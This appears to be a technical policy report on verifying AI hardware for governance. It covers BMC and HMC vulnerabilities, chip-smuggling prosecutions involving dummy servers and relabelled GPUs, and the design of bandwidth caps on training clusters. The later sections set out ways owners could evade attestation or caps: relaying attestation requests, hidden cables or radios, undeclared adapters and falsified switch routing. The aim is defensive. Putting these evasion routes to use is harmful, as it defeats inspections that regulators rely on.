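An owner may not need to change a BMC's firmware to run their own code on it. CVE-2026-65221 lets an administrator use an unsigned configuration backup to install code that survives a reset and runs as root whenever the BMC starts. Because the firmware stays the same, a signed digest of it would probably match the approved value while the owner's code was running. Moore rates the flaw as medium risk, which is fair for a company that trusts its administrators. For a verifier, it is one of the most serious flaws in the set and a good reason to ask whether a BMC's measurements cover its stored configuration.

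According to TechSpot, an administrator could also replace the keys that some BMCs use to check firmware, and flaws of this general type affect Supermicro, H3C and Dell. If a separate eRoT checks the BMC's firmware against its own keys, replacing the keys in the BMC should not be enough to pass that check.

TechSpot lists NVIDIA systems derived from OpenBMC among those with flaws in the login process, and Moore's results table includes NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPU. More than half the BMCs in a GB200 rack are on DPUs. In September, todb disclosed a critical flaw in OpenBMC's IPMI software that lets someone bypass the login, but the flaw helps outsiders far more than owners.

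Moore's slides suggest that giving the BMC password to a neutral party and leaving the owner with only the host would often fail. On OpenBMC, anyone with root access to the host's operating system can send IPMI commands over an internal channel with administrator rights and no password, including commands to create accounts. Chen and Oswald used host access in much the same way for PMFault. Companies that rent out whole servers disable the channel for this reason, and a governance scheme that relied on a neutral administrator would have to do the same and then check that it stayed off.

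### NVIDIA's advisories

The flaw most relevant to AI servers is CVE-2025-23337, in the HMC. According to GCVE (2025), a public database of security flaws, it lets someone with administrator access to the BMC become an administrator of the HMC. It affects GB200, GB300 and B300 systems. The table compares it with other flaws in NVIDIA's AI systems.

| Flaw | Part | Severity | Stated effects | Published |
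|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-23337 | HMC in GB200, GB300 and B300 | 6.7, medium | Code execution, higher privileges, disclosure or alteration of data, denial of service | September 2025 |
| CVE-2025-23302 | NVSwitch in Hopper systems | 4.2, medium | Denial of service | September 2025 |
| CVE-2025-23301 | GPU start-up firmware in HGX and DGX | 4.2, medium | Denial of service | September 2025 |
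| CVE-2025-33242 | ConnectX-8 microcontroller in B300 | 5.9, medium | Denial of service, alteration of data | March 2026 |
| CVE-2026-24185 | NVOS for GB300 | High | Higher privileges | August 2026 |
| CVE-2026-24218 | DGX OS | 8.1, high | Code execution, higher privileges, disclosure or alteration of data, denial of service | 2026 |

Like the Supermicro flaws' scores, the HMC flaw's score of 6.7 understates the risk from an owner. If the flaw required no privileges, it would score 8.4. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, rated the technical impact as "total" and recorded no exploitation.

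An owner who controlled the HMC could edit the baseboard's inventory and sensor readings before they reached the BMC, and could drop or delay the GPUs' signed reports, but not forge them. The main loss is that the BMC and HMC would no longer be separate obstacles to tampering. A verifier would learn nothing extra from finding that their records agreed, because one dishonest administrator could have written both.

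The affected versions are GB200 1.2, GB300 "0.8 dev drop" and B300 0.6. The last two look like development releases, so the flaw may have reached few production machines of those types. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) announced an update. A vulnerable release could still match NVIDIA's reference values, so a verifier would have to stop accepting it.

*CVE-2025-23302 Detail* (2025), from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes the NVSwitch flaw as a misconfiguration that could let an attacker set an unsafe level of debug access on the switch chip, which NVIDIA calls LS10. NVIDIA lists only denial of service as the effect, but the score in Enginsight's *CVE-2025-23302* also allows for a limited loss of integrity. GCVE lists Hopper HGX and DGX systems as affected, with no known exploitation. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23301* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute,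 gives the same description and score for a related flaw in the GPUs' start-up firmware.

These notices do not show whether debug access could change which GPUs a switch connects or expose a signing key. NVIDIA could settle this for verifiers by saying what the debug level permits and whether the switch's signed measurements include that level.

The B300 flaw is similar. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-33242* (2026) describes a way to modify unsupported registers in the ConnectX-8's microcontroller and put the microcontroller in a bad state. GCVE (2026) classifies the weakness as one in which a debug mode can override hardware locks. ConnectX-8 adapters can sign measurements, but it is unclear from the notices whether this microcontroller is part of the adapter chip or a separate part. If it is separate, the adapter's signature may not cover it.

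### Later bulletins in 2026

NVIDIA's August 2026 updates included one for NVOS, the switch-tray operating system that controls which GPUs can communicate. AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026) describes a high-severity flaw in NVOS's remote login configuration that could give a user more privileges. Version 25.0.2.4438 fixes it on GB300 systems. The flaw is more relevant to the question of composition than most BMC flaws, but an owner who already administers NVOS gains from it only if NVIDIA restricts what administrators can do.

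The DGX OS flaw arose because NVIDIA's factory copied one base image onto many systems, leaving them with identical SSH host keys. Clients use these keys to recognise a server at remote login. According to Enginsight's *CVE-2026-24218*, sharing them allows one machine to impersonate another. A verifier who relied on the SSH key to identify a server could therefore have been examining a different one, without the owner having to defeat any protection.

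The clearest case in 2026 of a privileged user reaching protected firmware involves a desktop computer, the DGX Spark. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47626* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 8.2 and lists code execution among its effects.

### Attacks on BMCs in use

CVE-2024-54085 was the first BMC flaw on CISA's list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited. It is in MegaRAC, BMC firmware that AMI supplies to many server makers, and it lets a remote attacker bypass the login through Redfish. The security company Eclypsium disclosed it in March 2025, according to TechSpot's *Critical flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware puts thousands of servers at risk*, and CISA added it to the list on 25 June. The GCVE entry includes CISA's assessment that exploitation is active and that attackers can automate it, but does not name victims or describe what the attackers did.

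Moore traces criminal use of BMCs back further, to the JungleSec ransomware of 2018. For a verifier, the most instructive case is iLOBleed, an implant that the Iranian security company Amnpardaz found in HPE's iLO 4 controllers in 2021. It had been present since about 2020, remained after the server's operating system was reinstalled, and could wipe the server's disks on command. When an administrator tried to upgrade the controller's firmware, the implant faked the upgrade and stayed in place.

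The administrator would have seen the new version number in the inventory while the old, infected firmware kept running. An owner could deceive a verifier the same way. A signed digest from a separate root of trust would have exposed the deception if the digest covered the infected code.

Patches alone did not stop an earlier campaign against HP's controllers, which was probably the same one. Ars Technica's *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware* reports that HP had fixed the flaw four years before, but the victims had not installed the update. Those owners were careless, but an owner who wants to keep a flaw exploitable can deliberately skip the update, so a verifier should set a deadline for installing each security update.

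## Case reports: servers and chips that were not what they were reported to be

People can misreport AI hardware without exploiting a flaw in a management controller. In two US criminal cases from 2025 and 2026, prosecutors describe people doing so with non-working machines, stickers and a hair dryer. Both cases concern export controls, which require a licence from the US Department of Commerce to send advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, to China. The prosecutors' accounts are allegations that no court has yet tested, except where a defendant has pleaded guilty.

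### Dummy servers in a warehouse

The larger case, *United States v. Liaw*, is before a federal court in Manhattan. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Liaw was a co-founder and board member of a US server maker, Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The indictment does not name the company, but Supermicro has acknowledged that the case involves two of its employees and a contractor.

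Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of the maker's servers in 2024 and 2025 while falsely claiming to be the end user, and that a logistics firm then repacked servers in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. The group allegedly diverted $510 million worth of servers in a few weeks of April and May 2025 alone. At an assumed $300,000 for each eight-GPU server, $2.5 billion would buy about 8,300 servers.

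The defendants allegedly filled the buyer's storage sites with thousands of dummies, non-working replicas of the servers, to deceive the maker's compliance staff. The maker audited one warehouse in August 2025. Before a later inspection by the Commerce Department, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto some of the same dummies and their boxes, then repacked the dummies in the maker's packaging. Surveillance cameras recorded the work.

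*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates that inspection to December 2025. According to the indictment it cites, the servers contained H100, H200 and B200 GPUs. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it appear the buyer had enough data-centre space for its purchases.

Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026). Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls, and will be sentenced in September 2027 (Constantin, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Patel (*Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026) reports that the fourth count was obstruction of justice and that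 Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027. Sun's plea makes the account of the dummies more credible, but it proves nothing against Liaw. Supermicro, which is not a defendant, says that the alleged conduct broke its rules and that its current senior leaders did not know about it.

### Which signed evidence would have exposed the dummies

A non-working replica has no signing key, so an inspector could have exposed it by asking for a signed report. But a boxed server has no power, so even a genuine one cannot answer. The inspector would have to choose servers at random, have them unpacked and switched on, send each GPU a fresh random number from the inspector's own computer, and check the key that signed each reply against the maker's records for that serial number. Moving a serial-number sticker to a replica would not help the owner, because the key stays in the genuine chip.

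The inspector would not need to test every machine. If a fraction f of the servers are dummies and the inspector tests n of them, the chance of missing every dummy is about

(1 − f)ⁿ

EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) mentions an inspection involving 2,107 servers. If 10% of a group that size were dummies, an inspector who tested 30 at random would miss them all about 4% of the time. If 1% were dummies, the inspector would need about 315 tests to have the same chance of missing them all. If nearly every server were a dummy, as prosecutors seem to allege here, the first test would probably find one.

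The same test could have failed if run over the internet, because attestation does not establish where a chip is. If the buyer still had access to the real servers, those servers could have returned genuine reports from China while the dummies sat in the warehouse. Even during a visit, a more elaborate dummy could use a small computer inside it to relay the inspector's request to the real server. The inspector should therefore disconnect the machine from every network and watch for hidden radios.

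A "friendly" auditor of the kind alleged could not forge a GPU's signature, but could limit the tests to machines the owner had prepared, or pass the random numbers to someone beside the real servers. The party that relies on the inspection should therefore choose the inspector and the machines to be tested.

Electricity use would have been a useful separate check on the leases. An eight-GPU server of this kind can draw about 10 kW, so 8,300 of them at full load would need roughly 83 MW before cooling. A buyer that claims to be using that many servers should have that much power available. A verifier can't apply this check to servers that are said to be in storage, which is a good reason to treat long storage as suspicious.

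### Purchases through a front company

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed a new version of the indictment that adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao, according to the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). The prosecutors allege that the defendants diverted servers partly on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and its customers.

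Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) reports that the server maker's compliance staff had blocked sales to Megaspeed in about February 2025. Prosecutors allege that Liaw then asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers on Shao's behalf, and wrote in a text message that Megaspeed was the real buyer. Shao and Chang remain fugitives. Megaspeed has said that its business is "legitimate and lawful" and that it is conducting an internal inquiry. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told lawmakers that NVIDIA had not found evidence that Megaspeed diverted NVIDIA chips.

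This allegation weakens one of the better defences against hidden GPUs, the maker's sales records, because they are reliable only if they name the real customer. The maker would have recorded more than 1,000 servers under the Japanese company's name. A verifier checking Megaspeed would not have known to ask about them, and signatures from Megaspeed's declared GPUs would not have revealed the GPUs in those servers.

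A verifier could reduce the gap by requiring each new owner to register its GPUs' keys, so that a GPU with no registered owner would be a warning sign. This would work only if somebody found the GPU, or if the GPU needed regular permission to keep working.

### Relabelled GPUs in New Jersey

The second case began with a network that federal agents investigated as Operation Gatekeeper. Alan Hao Hsu and Hsu's company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. They had exported, or tried to export, H100 and H200 GPUs worth at least $160 million. The Wire China reports that Hsu initially agreed to buy more than 7,000 GPUs from Lenovo for about that sum. Lenovo called it a standard domestic sale to a customer that had falsified its identity and paperwork.

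Prosecutors also charged Benlin Yuan, who ran an IT company in Virginia, and Fanyue "Tom" Gong, who owned a technology company in New York. Both pleaded not guilty and face a jury trial in Houston. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a Commerce Department agent's sworn statement in the case against Yuan, describes the relabelling in detail.

On 12 May 2025 an undercover agent visited a warehouse in New Jersey and watched two workers cover or remove the NVIDIA labels on GPU baseboards and apply preprinted labels for "SANDKYAN", apparently an invented brand. One worker said this was for "export purposes". By the next day the boxes had new serial numbers and listed their contents as "Adapter Group", made in Taiwan. Someone had also put fresh tape over the anti-tampering tape.

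The agents removed the goods. A member of the network believed that the undercover agent had stolen them and agreed to pay $1 million for their return, but wanted an inspection first. Yuan allegedly organised six inspectors, who opened the boxes on 27 May and checked them against an inventory while agents watched. The government detained the goods the next day and made its own list. The two lists compare as follows.

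| Inspectors' inventory | Government's list |
|---|---|
| 91 H200 baseboards | 91 H200 baseboards |
| 43 A100 "modules" | 20 A100 baseboards and 23 baseboards of unknown model |
| 14 "cards" | 14 boxes, each of ten H200 units |
| 2 whole servers and 29 "motherboards" | 31 Supermicro servers |

Each list has 179 items and the totals match row by row, so the 23 baseboards that the agents could not identify because of altered labels are probably A100 baseboards. If so, the smugglers' private inventory was a better guide to what they were than the markings on the hardware. Counting by eye can also mislead, since the 14 "cards" on one list in the third row may be 140 GPUs on the other.

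Signed evidence could have identified much of this hardware despite the false labels. The 91 H200 baseboards hold 728 GPUs, and each GPU could produce signed proof of its identity once someone installed its baseboard in a suitable server and turned it on. NVIDIA's GPU attestation starts with the H100's generation, one after the A100's, so the same test would not have identified the model of the 23 unknown baseboards.

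Attestation would not have stopped the shipments at the border either, because the goods travel switched off. Fox found that a New York shipper had declared similar "adapters" as needing no licence and left the export classification blank. A customs officer who doubted the description would still have had to open a box to check it.

### Other diversion cases

Public accounts of several other prosecutions involving the same kinds of servers give more detail about where the machines went and who bought them than about any attempt to disguise the hardware. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* covers an indictment that reproduces a December 2023 purchase order for a server model sold by Supermicro. Prosecutors have not accused Supermicro of wrongdoing. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced an arrest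 in October. In August, Taiwan charged nine people, including one from NVIDIA and two from Supermicro, according to the Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026).

| Case | Hardware | Latest reported state |
|---|---|---|
| Liaw, Chang, Sun and Shao (New York) | About $2.5 billion of servers | Liaw pleaded not guilty and awaits trial; Sun pleaded guilty; Chang and Shao are fugitives |
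| Hsu and Hao Global (Houston) | At least $160 million of GPUs, exported or attempted | Pleaded guilty; sentencing set for February 2026 |
| Yuan and Gong (Houston) | Relabelled GPUs, including about $30 million worth detained in New Jersey | Pleaded not guilty; jury trial to come |
| Three defendants, second indictment of March 2026 | Supermicro GPU servers | Indicted |
| Owner of a California technology company | More than $300 million of servers | Arrested in October 2026 on three counts |
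| Nine defendants in Taiwan | "High-end AI servers" | Charged in August 2026 |

These cases include only schemes that investigators discovered, so they are not a representative sample of all diversion. They are good evidence that people will handle thousands of machines by hand when enough money is at stake. They provide little evidence about firmware tampering, which none of the defendants seems to have needed.

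### GPUs rebuilt with more memory

The smuggling cases involved ordinary chips with false descriptions. Workshops and hobbyists have also changed what GPUs can do, mostly using consumer cards and older server parts.

NVIDIA sold the GeForce RTX 4090, a consumer card, with 24 GB of memory, but workshops in China sell versions with 48 GB. They remove the GPU chip from its original board and solder it to one with memory chips on both sides. A simpler conversion doubled the GeForce RTX 3070's 8 GB by replacing each memory chip with a higher-capacity one and changing a few board connections that identify the memory to the GPU.

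In both cases the limit came mainly from the wiring and components, and skilled soldering overcame it. The card's firmware also has to accept the new arrangement, so a maker could use signed firmware to make the conversion harder. The conversion would be far more difficult on an H100, whose memory is inside the same package as the GPU.

A verifier who recorded only the model name would get a converted card's memory wrong by a factor of two. A signed identity might not help, because the GPU chip is genuine. The signed report would have to include the amount of memory, or a measurement of the board settings that determine it.

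### Server GPUs on third-party boards

NVIDIA's V100, a server GPU from 2017, comes in a version called SXM2, a flat module that plugs into a server board instead of a PCIe slot. Used modules are cheap, and small manufacturers sell boards that connect two or four of them over NVLink. The buyer gets a group of linked GPUs that no major server maker built and that appears in no server maker's records.

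The limited supply of suitable boards kept these modules inside approved servers until other companies worked out the wiring. The V100 can link directly to its neighbours. An eight-GPU Hopper baseboard, with its NVSwitches and several roots of trust, would be much harder to copy, so success with the V100 is weak evidence that anyone could do the same with the H100.

The V100 predates NVIDIA's GPU attestation. If someone mounted newer GPUs on an unofficial board, each GPU could still return a valid report with its own key and approved firmware. A verifier who knew about the GPUs might detect the unofficial board by also asking for signed reports from the original baseboard's controller and switches, which would be missing.

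### A driver that restored direct transfers

The RTX 4090 has no NVLink connector, and NVIDIA's driver did not let two of these cards send data directly to each other over PCIe, so the data had to pass through main memory, which is slower. In April 2024 tiny corp, a computer company founded by the programmer George Hotz, published a modified version of NVIDIA's open-source kernel driver that restored direct transfers.

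The hardware could already make these transfers, and the restriction was in software running on the owner's computer, so nobody had to open a card or break a signature. The modified driver did not give the cards NVLink, which needs a connector they lack.

| Modification | Where the limit was | What gave way | Would a GPU's signed report expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More memory on consumer cards | Circuit board and memory chips, with some firmware settings | Wiring and components | Only if it covered the memory fitted |
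| V100 modules on third-party boards | Design and supply of server boards | Wiring | No, the V100 predates GPU attestation |
| Direct transfers between RTX 4090 cards | Driver | Software | Probably not, because the driver runs on the host |

None of these modifications restored a function that the maker had disabled by blowing fuses in the chip. This is some evidence that fuses are effective, but hobbyists choose the easiest targets, and few have the budget of a large data-centre owner. The driver is the most instructive example for a rule about how GPUs exchange data. NVIDIA's "driver" measurements would be an uncertain defence, since a developer reported passing NVIDIA's attestation with a modified kernel module on a GPU that supports attestation.

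### The disputed report of implanted chips

In October 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* published *The Big Hack*, which alleged that Chinese operatives had added tiny chips to Supermicro server boards during manufacture. It reported that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon, and that the implants could reach the BMC and alter the server's behaviour. The article relied on anonymous sources.

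Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's report in unusually specific terms. The US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt the companies' statements. In December 2018 Supermicro announced that an outside investigations firm had tested a sample of its boards, including the type pictured in the article, and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer account in 2021, which Supermicro also rejected.

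Nobody has publicly produced one of the implanted boards. If thousands existed, as the article implied, at least one should probably have reached an independent laboratory by now. The attack is technically plausible, and researchers have since built cheap interposers for flash and memory links, but a verifier should not count the article's claim as a documented case.

Signed evidence might still have missed such an implant, because the extra chip would have no key and would not be on any list of parts to check. A separate root of trust could detect changes to the BMC's stored firmware but might miss code altered on its way to the BMC, as it might with an interposer on the flash wires. X-raying the board or comparing it with the maker's design files would be a better test for an extra chip.

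## Design studies: limits on cluster size and bandwidth, and rewiring around them

Some proposals for governing AI would let an owner keep any number of chips but limit how many can work together at full speed. Large training runs need thousands of chips that exchange data continually, while many other jobs need only a small group. An owner could evade this limit by rewiring the machines. Even valid signed reports from every chip would not rule that out, because they do not cover the cabling.

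### Fixed sets and adjustable caps

The best-known proposal is the "fixed set", from RAND, a US policy research organisation. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a manufacturer assembling chips into a pod and authorising each one to exchange data at high speed only with the others in that pod. Links to anything outside would be very slow. A root of trust would protect the arrangement, and the chips would stop working if they detected altered firmware or an added chip.

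An adjustable cap limits how many peers a chip can have, instead of giving it a permanent list of them. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identity of any other chip before exchanging data with it. It refuses new peers once it reaches its maximum, which a regulator can raise or lower. This should make repairs easier, because chips in large clusters fail regularly and a permanent list needs a secure way to admit replacements. O'Gara and colleagues list how to do this as an open question.

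Neither kind of chip exists yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 governance mechanisms and gave networking limits built into chips the lowest of four feasibility ratings, "speculative". It gave limits imposed by equipment outside the chip a higher rating, "near-term".

The circuits for such a limit may take little space. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) simulated ways to slow the memory system inside a GPU, including a rate limiter, and estimated that these would add fewer than about 10,000 one-bit storage circuits. A rate limiter on a link might be similarly small, though they did not design one. They also assumed that nobody could alter the chip's hardware, but an owner under verification might try to.

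### The A800 and H800

The US government has already used the bandwidth between chips as a legal test. In October 2022 it began to require a licence to export AI chips to China, but only those that passed a threshold for computing performance and could also exchange at least 600 GB/s with other chips, counting both directions. A chip that someone could program to reach 600 GB/s also met the bandwidth test.

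NVIDIA's A100 had an interconnect bandwidth of exactly 600 GB/s. Within weeks, NVIDIA offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing performance but only 400 GB/s of bandwidth. NVIDIA said that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. The H800 followed in 2023, also with 400 GB/s, compared with 900 GB/s for the H100.

These limits were too mild to prevent large training runs. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. By then, the US government's October 2023 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Federal Register, 2023), had replaced the old criteria with two simpler paragraphs. These dropped bandwidth and used a chip's total processing performance and its performance relative to its area, so the A800 and H800 now needed licences. NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, instead had 900 GB/s of bandwidth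 but much less computing performance.

A fixed set would be far stricter than the 2022 rule, because it would keep links inside a pod fast but make links outside it hundreds of times slower. It could still become part of export policy. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, suggests selling chips in fixed sets, or with restricted bandwidth, to prevent unauthorised training. The US security think tank CNAS (2024) recommends exempting exported hardware from new restrictions if it has approved security and governance features.

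### How much data a training step moves

In data-parallel training, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different examples. Each group computes gradients, which indicate how to change the model's parameters. The groups then average their gradients so every copy changes in the same way. According to the survey *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), the bandwidth between devices often determines whether splitting one model across them is feasible.

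A model with 70 billion parameters has 140 GB of gradients at two bytes per value. A common way to average them is the ring all-reduce, in which N GPUs each send data only to the next GPU in a ring.

1. Each GPU divides its gradients into N equal parts.
2. In each of N − 1 rounds, every GPU sends one part to the next GPU, which adds it to its own. At the end, each GPU holds the complete sum for one part.
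3. In another N − 1 rounds, the GPUs pass the completed parts round the ring until every GPU has them all.

The amount that each GPU sends is therefore

2 × (N − 1)/N × 140 GB

which is 245 GB for eight GPUs and approaches 280 GB for a large ring. The time depends on the slowest link.

| Bandwidth in each direction | Example | Time to send 280 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 450 GB/s | NVLink on an H100 | 0.6 seconds |
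| 200 GB/s | NVLink on an A800 or H800 | 1.4 seconds |
| 50 GB/s | One 400 Gb/s network adapter | 5.6 seconds |
| 1 GB/s | A proposed limit on links outside a pod | 280 seconds |

Suppose each step also takes ten seconds of computing, and the GPUs can compute and communicate at the same time. The first three bandwidths then need not slow the run, but 1 GB/s makes it 28 times slower. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) estimated that the links between satellites would make training a trillion-parameter model 100 to 1,000 times slower.

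Each GPU in the ring exchanges data with only two others, so a limit of two peers per chip would still permit a ring of 10,000 GPUs. An adjustable cap would have to count every chip in the connected group, including those that a chip reaches only through others.

The 280-second figure assumes that each GPU sends a full set of gradients, but the chips in a pod usually divide the model among them. If 128 GPUs each handled an equal share, each would send about 2.2 GB and finish in 2.2 seconds at 1 GB/s. The effect of a cap therefore depends heavily on whether it applies to each chip or to the whole pod.

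### Exchanging less data, less often

DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, reduces the need for fast links between groups. Each group trains its own copy of the model for H steps without contacting the others. The groups then exchange the total change in their copies:

average change = (1/M) × sum over M groups of (weights H steps ago − weights now)

A second optimisation step applies this average to the shared model. With H = 100, the groups communicate a hundredth as often. A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends fragments of the model at different times to avoid bursts of traffic, and uses four bits per value instead of 16.

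If the same 70-billion-parameter model exchanges four-bit values once every 100 steps, each exchange moves 70 GB out of each GPU, an average of 0.7 GB per step. At 1 GB/s, the average communication time falls from 280 seconds per step to 0.7 seconds, which the GPUs can easily overlap with ten seconds of computing. With an exchange every 24 steps, the average would still be only 2.9 seconds.

The evidence for four-bit values is good. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that four-bit values raised a two-billion-parameter model's loss (its prediction error) by only 0.09%, while two-bit values raised it by 32%. When each fragment was exchanged every 24 steps, the method matched ordinary training on benchmarks for models of up to nine billion parameters.

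Stronger compression may work in some cases. In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) simulated training over 1,000 km of optical fibre. Sending five-bit values instead of 16-bit ones tripled the update rate. One-bit values did no measurable harm early in the training of a small language model, but failed on a toy task where Reddy ran training to completion. Reddy concludes that the number of bits required is between one and five.

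In *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026), Google DeepMind also reports using the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions with 2 to 5 Gb/s between them. In a simulation of eight data centres, the method reduced the required bandwidth from 198 Gb/s to 0.84 Gb/s. Both tests used less than the proposed limit of 1 GB/s (8 Gb/s).

Other methods relax the requirement that all the groups synchronise together. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces the exact global average with exchanges that keep the copies close to one another. Its results range from comparable to nearly the same as DiLoCo's. An owner using such a method would not need a central server that a verifier could look for.

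Ansari cites earlier work in which startups trained models of up to ten billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, but says it is unclear how well these methods work for the largest models. The published tests involve models much smaller than the 405-billion-parameter one used below. However, Douillard and colleagues found that their method compared better with ordinary training as models grew, so a verifier would be unwise to choose a limit that works only if such methods fail at larger sizes.

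### How low a limit would have to be

Ansari found no quantitative analysis of a threshold that would prevent frontier training while permitting legitimate high-performance computing. Scher and Thiergart (2024) give a partial answer in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, where they work through an example for pods of 128 H100s using published figures for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They call their limit illustrative and consider only language models, so Ansari's broader question remains open.

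They calculated that each pod would exchange about 812 GB of gradients in each direction every 6.2 seconds. Answering users' requests would take the same pod about 1.5 million times less bandwidth, because it only has to receive and send text. To allow for better training methods, they assumed that the pods could communicate 100 times less often and compress each exchange 100-fold.

| Use of a 128-GPU pod, or limit on it | Bandwidth in each direction |
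|---|---|
| Ordinary data-parallel training | 131 GB/s |
| Limit of 1 GB/s for each GPU | 128 GB/s in total |
| Training with 10,000 times less communication | 13.1 MB/s |
| Scher and Thiergart's suggested limit for the pod | 125 KB/s (1 Mb/s) |
| Reading text from users | 85 KB/s |

The second row in the table comes from a limit that would keep communication outside a pod below 1 GB/s, which Ansari traces to a US Commerce Department request for comment. If the limit applied to each chip separately, a 128-GPU pod could train almost as fast as before, or perhaps at half speed with a ring all-reduce. If it applied to the pod as a whole, it would still allow 76 times the bandwidth of Scher and Thiergart's low-communication case.

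Their own limit would slow that case about 100-fold. They took their assumption of 100-fold compression from an experiment on fine-tuning, which means adjusting an already trained model. That is well beyond the four-bit result for training from scratch, so they have left a sensible margin.

They also considered pipeline parallelism, in which each pod holds a few layers of the model and passes intermediate results to the next. With a model designed for this purpose, 1 Mb/s would carry 12.5 tokens (pieces of text) a second. Even if compression multiplied that by 100, training would be about 2,000 times slower than it was for Llama.

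A single pod can still train a model. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At the speed in Scher and Thiergart's figures, that training would take about 70 days on 128 such pods, or roughly 24 years on one. Newer GPUs would shorten these times, so a limit set as a number of chips would loosen with each generation.

The main practical problem is loading the model, which would take about 75 days at 1 Mb/s. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest a physical switch that occasionally allows fast transfers, perhaps once every 48 hours. But at 400 Gb/s, a pod could send out a complete set of updates in 16 seconds. Pods that exchanged updates every 48 hours would train for about 28,000 steps between exchanges, compared with at most 500 in the experiments Scher and Thiergart cite. Training this way would probably work badly, and the verifier could prevent it by allowing only incoming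 data during the fast period.

### Four ways to rewire around a limit

Low-communication training makes cheating easier because the hidden connection can be slow. An ordinary 1 Gb/s network cable carries 125 MB/s, enough for about nine pods at 13.1 MB/s each. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could carry averaged gradients between clusters that are supposed to be separate. The owner would not have to defeat the protection on every GPU.

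The simplest way to add a link between pods is to run a cable between two ports that should be empty. The GPUs' reports can all be true while the list of active links, which the BMC or the switch's operating system usually supplies, is false. The best check is for inspectors to compare the cables with an approved plan and seal unused ports. A full GB200 rack is relatively easy to check for extra NVLink cables because its GPUs use every switch port, so a new cable would have to displace an existing connection. Inspecting cables would not reveal radio links. Scher and Thiergart note that 500 Mb/s, roughly the speed of a 5G phone, could be enough for distributed training, and suggest enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals.

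If the rule limits traffic through the declared network adapters, data can leave through an undeclared one. A GPU can send the data over PCIe to the CPU, which sends it out through the extra adapter. This works only if the server's inventory omits that adapter or lists it as something else. The BMC's own network port might also work if the path to it from the CPU is fast enough. A verifier could compare the amount of data leaving the GPUs with the amount leaving the declared adapters. H100s already count PCIe and NVLink traffic, but Ansari points out that NVIDIA designed the counters for debugging and that firmware interfaces can access them. GPUs also exchange data with the CPU for legitimate reasons, so a mismatch would justify an inspection but would not prove cheating.

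*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes monitoring traffic where the whole cluster connects to the outside world instead of at each chip. This avoids counting every adapter. It would capture data from an undeclared adapter if the data left through the monitored connection, but would miss data sent over a separate cable or between two pods inside the cluster.

A switch could connect two pods while its firmware, or the software that controls it, falsely reports them as separate. Signed measurements could expose modified firmware, but approved firmware can carry out an unapproved routing instruction from an administrator. The signed report would also need to include the routing table, which is not in the published list of measurements for NVIDIA's NVLink6 switch chip. Test messages between GPUs could reveal a forbidden route while it was open, but the owner could close it before the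 test. The GPUs could also encrypt their traffic with keys that only authorised peers receive. This would be a stronger protection because GPUs in the wrong pod could not read the data sent to them.

**A relay can make a distant chip look local.** A device inside the pod answers in place of a chip that is somewhere else. This device could be a modified retimer, a purpose-built interposer or a host running relay software. Only the chip's apparent location has to be false, so the chip itself can be genuine, as with a relayed attestation request. A chip 10 km away adds at least 100 microseconds to each round trip, which its supposed neighbours could detect by timing its replies. A chip in the next rack may be impossible to distinguish from a local one, because a retimer's permitted delay already corresponds to about 13 metres of cable.

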